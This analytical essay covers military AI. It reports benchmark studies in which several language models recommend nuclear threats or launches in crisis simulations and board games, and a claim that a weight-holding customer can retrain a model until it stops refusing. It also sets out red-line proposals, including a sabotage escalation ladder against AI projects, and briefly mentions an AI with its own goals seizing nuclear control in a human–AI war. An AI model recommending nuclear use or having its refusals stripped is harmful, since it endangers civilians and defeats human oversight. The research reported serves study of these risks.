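Two studies published in August 2026 produced almost opposite results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers put real countries in the scenarios and asked eight models to choose a course of action, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

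Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On this evidence, models treat using nuclear weapons as a serious threshold, but not threatening to use them.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) instead asked nine models to make the last move in a board game about an imaginary resource. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the opponent and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions demanded a win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the best move, to see whether any model would refuse. Four of the models launched in at least 83% of runs in every version of the game, including those in which their side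 was already winning easily.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Setting | Nuclear choice counted | How often GPT-5.2 made it |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: separate questions about real countries | Use of nuclear force | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*: crisis games without a deadline | Tactical use or worse | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*: crisis games with a deadline | Tactical use or worse | 100% of games |
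| Touchent: last move of a board game | Launch that destroys the opponent | 93–100% of runs |

These rates are not strictly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one, but that difference alone can't explain such a wide range. Any claim about whether GPT-5.2 stays below the nuclear threshold needs to specify its instructions, what it could lose in the scenario and whether anyone can retaliate. A government trying to predict how an enemy's model will behave would know few of these things.

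The language used also changed how often some models launched. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese more often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions. The models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too.

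Touchent looked for moral arguments in the models' reasoning, as Tannenwald had done with American officials. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning contained moral words in 13 of its 30 English runs with its side ahead, and the model launched in one of those 13. It launched in 11 of the other 17. The words may not have caused the restraint, since a model produces its reasons and its decision together. Still, the result suggests that something like a nuclear taboo can appear in a model without prompting, and that it is fragile.

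Jensen and colleagues also asked models each question five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time, and found that the models' answers often changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five runs. An AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and talks on the next makes the side it advises harder to predict, which weakens any tacit limit, even if its average behaviour is moderate.

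The answers also varied by country. Averaged over all models, a nuclear threat or strike made up 31% of the answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy, since models advising China, for instance, sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Without answers from human experts to the same questions, we cannot tell how much of the difference is prejudice.

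It is less clear whether models consistently separate tactical from strategic nuclear use. In some versions of the crisis questions, Jensen and colleagues added a warning that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned either a tactical or a strategic strike as a possible response. Only two of the eight models answered differently depending on which strike the text mentioned. This may not contradict Payne's finding of a strong line between the two, because the answer list had only one option for using nuclear weapons, so models could not choose a tactical strike while ruling out a strategic one.

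The newer studies use far more capable models, longer crises and many more repetitions than the work of 2024, but they have not shown a steady trend towards either restraint or aggression. The earlier finding that has held up best is that small changes to a scenario can change a model's choice. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models than the ones in these experiments, so the exact rates may already be out of date. An army would also give its system its own instructions, data and tools, and perhaps extra training, so tests of a general chatbot are only a rough guide to what that system would do.

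### Whether models find the same focal points

Simulated crises are a poor test of whether two sides would settle on the same limit without talking, because the designers have already listed the options and ranked them by severity. Coordination puzzles like those Schelling used are a more direct test.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to more than 20 models. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They put each question to each model 90 times, varying the order of the answers, and calculated how likely two randomly chosen players were to choose the same answer.

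When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They had most trouble where the obvious answer depended on culture. In Nottingham, people used several clues to find an answer that stood out, while the models tended to pick whatever was in the middle.

More reasoning did not help and sometimes made things worse. GPT-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, would write a long analysis and then choose the first answer on the list. The list was in random order, so its partner might have seen a different answer first.

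Models from the same family, such as different versions of Meta's Llama, coordinated much better than a mixed group. This could help two armies that used closely related models. Armies using models from different companies or countries would have less reason to expect the same line to seem obvious to both. In a war between humans and AIs, copies of one model on the AI side could probably coordinate easily with each other.

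A score in these puzzles measures agreement within a group, so models and people can both score high while choosing different answers. To test how well models coordinate with people, Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players divide discs on a board. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired models with choices that university students had made earlier. The students earned about 32 points on average with GPT-oss-120B and about 19 with a smaller version of the same model. The larger model did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player.

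Distance on a board is an easy clue, like the river on Schelling's map, and both sides in this game wanted to avoid disagreement, whereas enemies may have a reason to pretend they do not see the line. The researchers found one simple way to improve the models' scores, which was to ask for the answer most culturally relevant to humans. With that instruction, the models matched or beat people on both sets of questions. An army could give such an instruction only to its own model, not to the enemy's.

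The old weapon categories are probably an easier case than these puzzles, because models were trained on a great deal of text about those categories. Payne's models recognised the nuclear threshold without help. A new limit on AI weapons or data centres would have no such history, and none of these experiments tested whether people and models would independently choose the same limit.

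## Limits that governments and companies have accepted or refused

Limits on military AI have a short history, but since 2024 governments have discussed several openly, and some companies have written limits into their contracts. The limits that states accept are evidence of which new categories they are ready to recognise. Their refusals may be better evidence, because governments rarely oppose a rule that would place no burden on them.

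### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes these words from the White House readout, the US government's published summary of the meeting. Unlike a treaty, a readout is unsigned, and each government writes its own.

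Older limits mostly concern a weapon or a target, whereas this one concerns whether a person or a program makes the decision. That makes it fairly simple, like "no gas". The two leaders also give up little by accepting it, since they are unlikely to want a program to decide for them. But it covers only the last step. A president might have ten minutes to choose, relying on a warning that software produced and options that software ranked, and would still comply with the limit by making the final decision. Lonergan warns that building AI into the military decisions of two nuclear powers creates new risks even if neither fully hands over control of the weapons.

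The two countries returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. Shortly before the visit, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In its readout, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

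President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the agreement as covering major military decisions, which is narrower than Bessent's version. Udinmwen also notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

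| Meeting | In a government's written account | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| September 2026 | AI stays under human control (China); a dialogue and an incident channel (United States) | The channel should make the two countries less opaque to each other |
| November 2026 | AI stays "always under human control" (China) | "Joint guardrails"; humans take part in all military decisions made with AI |

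Between 2024 and 2026 the commitment widened from one decision to AI in general and became less definite. Almost any army could claim to keep its AI under human control, including one whose officers have 20 seconds to approve each target. Bessent's version would be a real restriction, since it would rule out weapons that attack without a further human decision. But in the same month, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on those weapons. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is still the clearest limit on AI that the two governments have put in writing.

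### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan argues that the 2026 agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to lead to escalation. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which removed no missiles but let the two leaders exchange messages quickly in a crisis.

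This explains why the United States and China would agree to anything despite their intense competition. Both expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Both also worry about what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A government that refuses to give up a capability may still want to hear quickly that an intrusion into its networks was a mistake.

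The description fits the dialogue and the channel better than the sentence on nuclear weapons, which limits conduct and is therefore a use limit, although a voluntary one. The informal Cold War restraint on anti-satellite weapons suggests that being voluntary may not matter much. The more serious weakness is that outsiders could not see a breach. Other countries can track the debris when a satellite breaks up in orbit, but a government that gave software authority to launch its missiles would keep that secret, and its rival might learn of it only after a launch.

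The statements are also promises between human governments only, so an AI system with its own goals would not have accepted any limits. They could still matter in a human–AI war, because a government that keeps its promise gives such a system less chance of controlling nuclear weapons when the war begins.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have had a more formal process, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States add separate protocols to this treaty to cover particular kinds of weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, after negotiations through the night.

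The conference instructed a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) sets out the terms:

- **Content.** The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to these weapons and how states can put them into practice. The experts will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing further.
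- **Deadline.** The group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 and report to the member states' meeting in 2028.
- **Legal force.** The mandate leaves this open. In its report, the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The conference therefore set no limit on any weapon. It advanced the work slightly, because the group's previous mandate, from 2023, was only to formulate elements that an instrument might contain. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

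### Who wanted a treaty and who did not

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable for AI weapons treaty talks, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol ready the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested allowing one more year. The United States wanted a non-binding document and much more time.

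| Proposal | Document | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument with its legal form undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A large majority of states supported a treaty. On 29 October a General Assembly committee had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes these states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument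 or being open to negotiating one.

The United States made a partly practical case for a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

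Russia also fought over procedure. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights stalled the opening day. The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The wording grew weaker over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes from draft to draft. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the description of motives may be one-sided, but the sequence of drafts is informative. By Thursday evening, the essential parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words that states have not agreed on. The proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal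 on the screen was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

This suggests that the opponents objected more to accepting any obligation than to what the category covers. States had already agreed on a working description of the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, including a set of elements for an instrument, which the conference then endorsed. The elements describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapon and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the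 time.

The elements also say how armies should use such weapons. A responsible human chain of command should control them, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. Commanders should suitably limit an operation's scale, duration, area and kinds of target. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. Armies should guard against biased data and against officers who trust a machine's output too readily.

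These are sensible instructions for an army, but most of them are matters of degree. An enemy cannot tell, for example, whether a commander limited a drone's search area "suitably". The ICRC wants two simpler rules, neither of which got consensus: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a ban on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. It says the second had wide support but was left out of the experts' final text. The ban on targeting people is the closest of these proposals to "no gas". But it would be harder to police than a ban on gas, because soldiers hit by a drone would often not know whether a pilot had chosen them.

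A majority could write a treaty outside the convention, and Løvold expects supporters to try, but the largest military powers could stay out of it, as they have with the landmine treaty. Even inside the convention, a protocol binds only the states that join it, and the laser protocol had 111 members in May 2026. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology to be effective. This is a serious objection to a treaty without the major powers, since it would not apply in the wars where these weapons are most likely to appear. But waiting is also risky, because armies may come to rely on autonomous drones, as they never did on blinding lasers, by 2028, or by 2031, when the United States wanted the experts to report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who think a few armed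 drones have already attacked on their own in war zones, though widespread use has not begun.

### How a supplier can enforce a limit

Companies can limit how armies use their AI without waiting for consensus among 128 states. When an army uses cloud-hosted AI, each request passes through computers that the provider runs. The provider can train the model to refuse certain tasks, check requests for signs of forbidden use, and close the customer's account if it finds them. Closing the account leaves the customer with no working copy of the model.

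Enforcing these limits depends on the provider knowing what its customer is doing. A request to translate a phone call looks the same whether the caller is a suspected bomber or one of a million people under surveillance. Cloud companies also promise customers privacy, and an intelligence agency will be especially reluctant to let outsiders see its data.

If the customer runs the model on its own machines, the provider can't cut off access by closing an account. The model may still refuse some tasks because of its training, but a customer that holds the weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. The remaining limit is the contract, which the provider would have to enforce in court, probably after the harm had occurred and against a government that could classify the evidence. If the developer has published the weights, it may not know who is using them.

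A supplier has the least control over the weapons that diplomats discussed in Geneva. A drone that has to keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio must run its model on board. The supplier has more control over large models that rank targets or search intercepted messages, as long as they stay in its cloud.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew cloud services from Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of the Israeli military. According to Just Security, the unit had reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands to store intelligence, including intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and to run a language model from OpenAI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

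Microsoft opened its review after The Guardian published an investigation; it had not found the problem by monitoring its customer. Smith said the review relied on the company's own business records and did not look at the customer's content. A host's power to cut access is therefore of limited use unless someone else discovers the breach.

Microsoft also cut off only one unit of the Israeli military. Israel was already using Amazon's cloud, partly for its AI capabilities. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted and planned to put it on Amazon's servers. Microsoft could enforce its own terms, but the surveillance could continue elsewhere unless other hosts set the same limit.

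### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the American government tested whether a supplier can maintain limits on how its own country's armed forces use its product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

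Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not rule out such weapons permanently and said they might one day be critical for national defence. Better models could therefore remove the company's reason for this limit on weapons, whereas it objected to mass surveillance on principle.

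Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. But it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The immediate dispute was therefore more about who had the right to forbid these two uses than about the uses themselves.

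Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that shuts a company's products out of military contracts. But according to Just Security, he intended to keep Claude running throughout American military systems for up to six months, and American forces reportedly kept using it in the war against Iran. The delay is better evidence that the armed forces depended on Claude and could not replace it quickly than that Claude was dangerous.

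Courts have so far ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. As of mid-November the appeals court's ruling stood, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

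### The case against a supplier's veto

The majority in the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army that plans operations around a model needs to know that the model will keep behaving the same way. A supplier that can alter or withdraw the model could interrupt an attack, or influence the decision to attack by threatening to alter or withdraw it. The government can also argue that ministers and commanders, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters and courts for what they do in war.

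Contract terms are also awkward to apply in battle. For example, an officer might mark out a valley and let a drone swarm pick its own targets inside it. The army and its supplier could reasonably disagree about whether the swarm is fully autonomous, and a commander cannot wait for lawyers to settle the question.

These are good reasons for a government to avoid depending on one company, and to buy from another if it dislikes the terms, but weaker reasons for treating a supplier as a threat when it has stated its terms openly in advance. Anthropic also told the court in California that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's classified systems. If that is right, the danger of a sudden withdrawal was smaller than the government claimed, but Anthropic's limit was also weaker, because it rested only on the contract and the model's training.

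### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

The contract gives the Pentagon more room than that list suggests. It permits use for all lawful purposes and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of some weapons, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so relaxing the policy later would not relax the contract. After public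 criticism, the two sides added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI relied more on how it supplied the models. They would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, with OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. This arrangement gives OpenAI a more practical means of enforcement than Anthropic said it had, and also much of the influence that the government called a security risk in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon apparently found a technical limit easier to accept than a written prohibition that went beyond its own rules.

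### Why company terms do not limit an enemy

Unlike a limit between enemies, a company's terms bind only its customer and do not depend on restraint by the customer's enemy. Microsoft did not ask whether that enemy had offered anything in return, and it needed no threat of retaliation because it could end the service.

The wartime limit on gas failed to protect people who could not retaliate in kind, but a company's terms of service can protect them. Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded could not threaten Israelis with equivalent surveillance, yet Microsoft's terms gave them some protection, though only for data on its servers.

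But the same independence means that a company's terms give the enemy no reason for restraint. If an American supplier forbids autonomous attacks, a rival army may see an advantage in making them. In the stag hunt, restraint requires confidence that the other side will also hold back. Company terms could add to that confidence, but only if the enemy could read them and believed that the government would not find a way around them. Washington's public refusal to accept Anthropic's restrictions gave rivals reason to believe that it would.

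A company can also drop a limit whenever its managers change their minds. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025.

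## Proposed new categories, and how each would work

A wartime limit on AI needs a boundary that both sides accept, which a company's terms cannot provide. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) asked what counts as an "arm" when the technology is digital, and whether new rules should regulate objects or behaviour. Later proposals have tried both. Some would put certain targets off limits or reserve certain decisions for people. Others would limit how much harm a system can do, how much computing power goes into it, or what capabilities it has.

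### The September 2026 safeguards

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the danger that concerns them, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the country under attack has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the interference.

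Jiang's first red line would bar AI from one function, deciding independently to use nuclear weapons. A launch that no person had decided on would breach it, and arguably so would giving software the authority to order one. The idea has wide support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus behind it. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found AI launch decisions fairly easy to disavow but have made no formal commitment to renounce them. The think tank CNAS (2026) urged President Trump to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level.

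The strongest objection is that compliance is hard to verify. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asks how meaningful such promises are when "it's really hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command and control". Jiang's rule also covers only the final decision, as does the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm; the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, not to decide on a launch, so a government could give that job to software without breaking Jiang's rule.

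Two more proposals concern targets. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Both proposals still permit an attack that a person orders. The victim would see the same intrusion either way, so it could not tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

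A ban on every attack on nuclear command would be simpler, but nuclear command shares equipment with other systems. Jiang warns that a cyberattack on satellite ground stations could compromise nuclear command (*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a brief for APLN, a research network on nuclear policy in Asia). An attacker targeting the satellite internet that enemy troops use might therefore break the ban by accident.

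Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, so disabling a hospital's network or a payment system would be a breach. Naming the sectors makes this clearer than the 2015 UN norm, which leaves each state to decide which infrastructure is critical. The rule would be hardest to apply to electricity, because military bases and arms factories often use the same grid as homes.

The proposals on human control depend on how "human control" is defined. Suppose an officer approves a list of 50 targets in the morning and drones attack them throughout the day. One government might count 50 human decisions and another only one. Jiang therefore asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same phrase for different levels of autonomy. The unofficial dialogue has begun work of this kind in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence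 terms* (2024), for which American and Chinese experts wrote parallel lists. Under a shared definition, any attack without the required approval would be a breach, but the enemy could not tell from the attack alone whether that approval had been given.

Rivals share an interest in human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country might insist its adversary keep people in charge, because a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous than one commanded by hostile officers.

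Finally, Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country's software might treat that response as an attack. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. As a counterexample, AsiaOne cites February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says officials in Beijing avoid talking until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A delay of that length is far too long for an exchange between automated systems.

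Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also favours mutually recognised red lines. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao suggests starting with Sisson's proposed ranking of risks.

### Limits by scale or spread of harm

A limit by effect would cover any weapon whose harm exceeds a certain amount or spreads beyond the attacker's control. Kallenborn's case for treating large drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction is one version. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a similar test to decide which technologies states should allow to spread. It would let a technology circulate freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and its harm can grow to a catastrophic scale. Where attackers have the advantage but the harm stays local, the paper considers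 restriction debatable.

An AI model that can design dangerous pathogens belongs in the restricted group, because they multiply after a small release. Giving the model to a terrorist group would be a breach. In war, a breach would be an attack that did more harm than agreed.

Such a wartime rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the harm until afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches internet-connected thermostats on and off every few minutes. This could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace, but for the first few minutes the victim would see only a nuisance.

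A limit based on whether software spreads is probably easier to apply than one based on how much harm it does. Software that copies itself between networks turns up in countries nobody meant to attack, as NotPetya did, and those countries can confirm what happened. No comparable sign separates an attack that kills 900 people from one that kills 1,100.

### Limits by computing power or capability

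A state can hide software more easily than the chips that run it. Persi Paoli and colleagues thought controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce, and suggested controlling AI chips, the equipment that makes them, or cloud infrastructure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes limiting computing power only in military AI, to avoid holding back civilian research. This proposal depends on a guess that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and the paper recommends that researchers test it.

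Under a computing limit, a breach would be clearly defined as a training run above the agreed ceiling. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. But a fixed ceiling would permit more capable models each year. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given level on an image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, after three years a training run at the ceiling would achieve what had once taken 16 times as much computing power. If the limit covered only military AI, an army could also take a large civilian model and adapt it.

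Other proposals would limit what a model can do. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, according to the South China Morning Post, but conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. A developer would breach the moratorium by building a model with a forbidden ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in power grids on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work, because the dangerous abilities are the ones armies want, and they propose threatening anyone who crosses a threshold instead.

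### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* is sabotage. The name of the scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument runs as follows:

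1. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
2. If that state lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to stay under control.
4. They can do so, because the project depends on large data centres, power plants and staff that are hard to protect.
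5. A state that understands this will not attempt to dominate the others.

The activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which would nominally equal a million human researchers.

They also outline an escalation ladder, with thresholds between its steps:

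1. Spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, including deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

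Under MAIM, one line marks the research that would provoke sabotage, and starting a recursion would breach it. Other lines limit the response, so firing a missile when a cyberattack would have been enough could also count as a breach. Of these, the line between cyberattacks and physical attacks is the most promising, since states have mostly kept to it in peacetime. The line between covert and open sabotage is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, but a developer who mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault gets no warning to stop.

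States would place large data centres far from cities to limit the damage from an attack, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They would use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers, so that an attacker could spare the consumer ones. They would also agree not to shield AI projects from attack, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would in any case take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

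Critics mostly attack the red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states cannot observe each other's progress reliably enough. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives its author's own view, adds that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no single day on which a rival could say the line had been crossed. Inspections would help, but the essay finds the argument for them circular because a state must threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet needs inspections to know when to threaten it.

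*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves enough time to intervene. It adds that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger a response. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

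The reply about timing is only partly reassuring. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's, a rival that needed three months to be sure would by then face two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. Vagueness is also more useful for deterrence than for limiting a conflict already under way. A state that does not know where the line is may stay well back from it, but once sabotage starts, each side needs to know where the other will stop.

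People also disagree about whether sabotage would be effective enough. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never halted them. Suppose a project costs *C*, success is worth *V*, and sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − *s*)*V* − *C*, so sabotage deters the project only if *s* is greater than 1 − *C*/*V*. If success is worth 100 times the cost, *s* must be greater than 99%.

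A saboteur could also threaten to inflict a further loss, as large as the prize, whenever it stopped the project. Sabotage would then need only about a 50% chance of success. MIRI expects states to need such punishment, through attacks beyond the AI project, and warns that it would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project, because early sabotage warns a rival and forces it to spend money on protection. The Gulf strikes support part of their case, since they put data centres out of action for months, and a training run that needs one huge site is easier to stop than a bank's software with copies elsewhere. But those strikes came during a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence. Two governments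 could easily disagree in the same way. The saboteur might believe it had acted defensively, while the victim believed it had suffered the first attack of a war.

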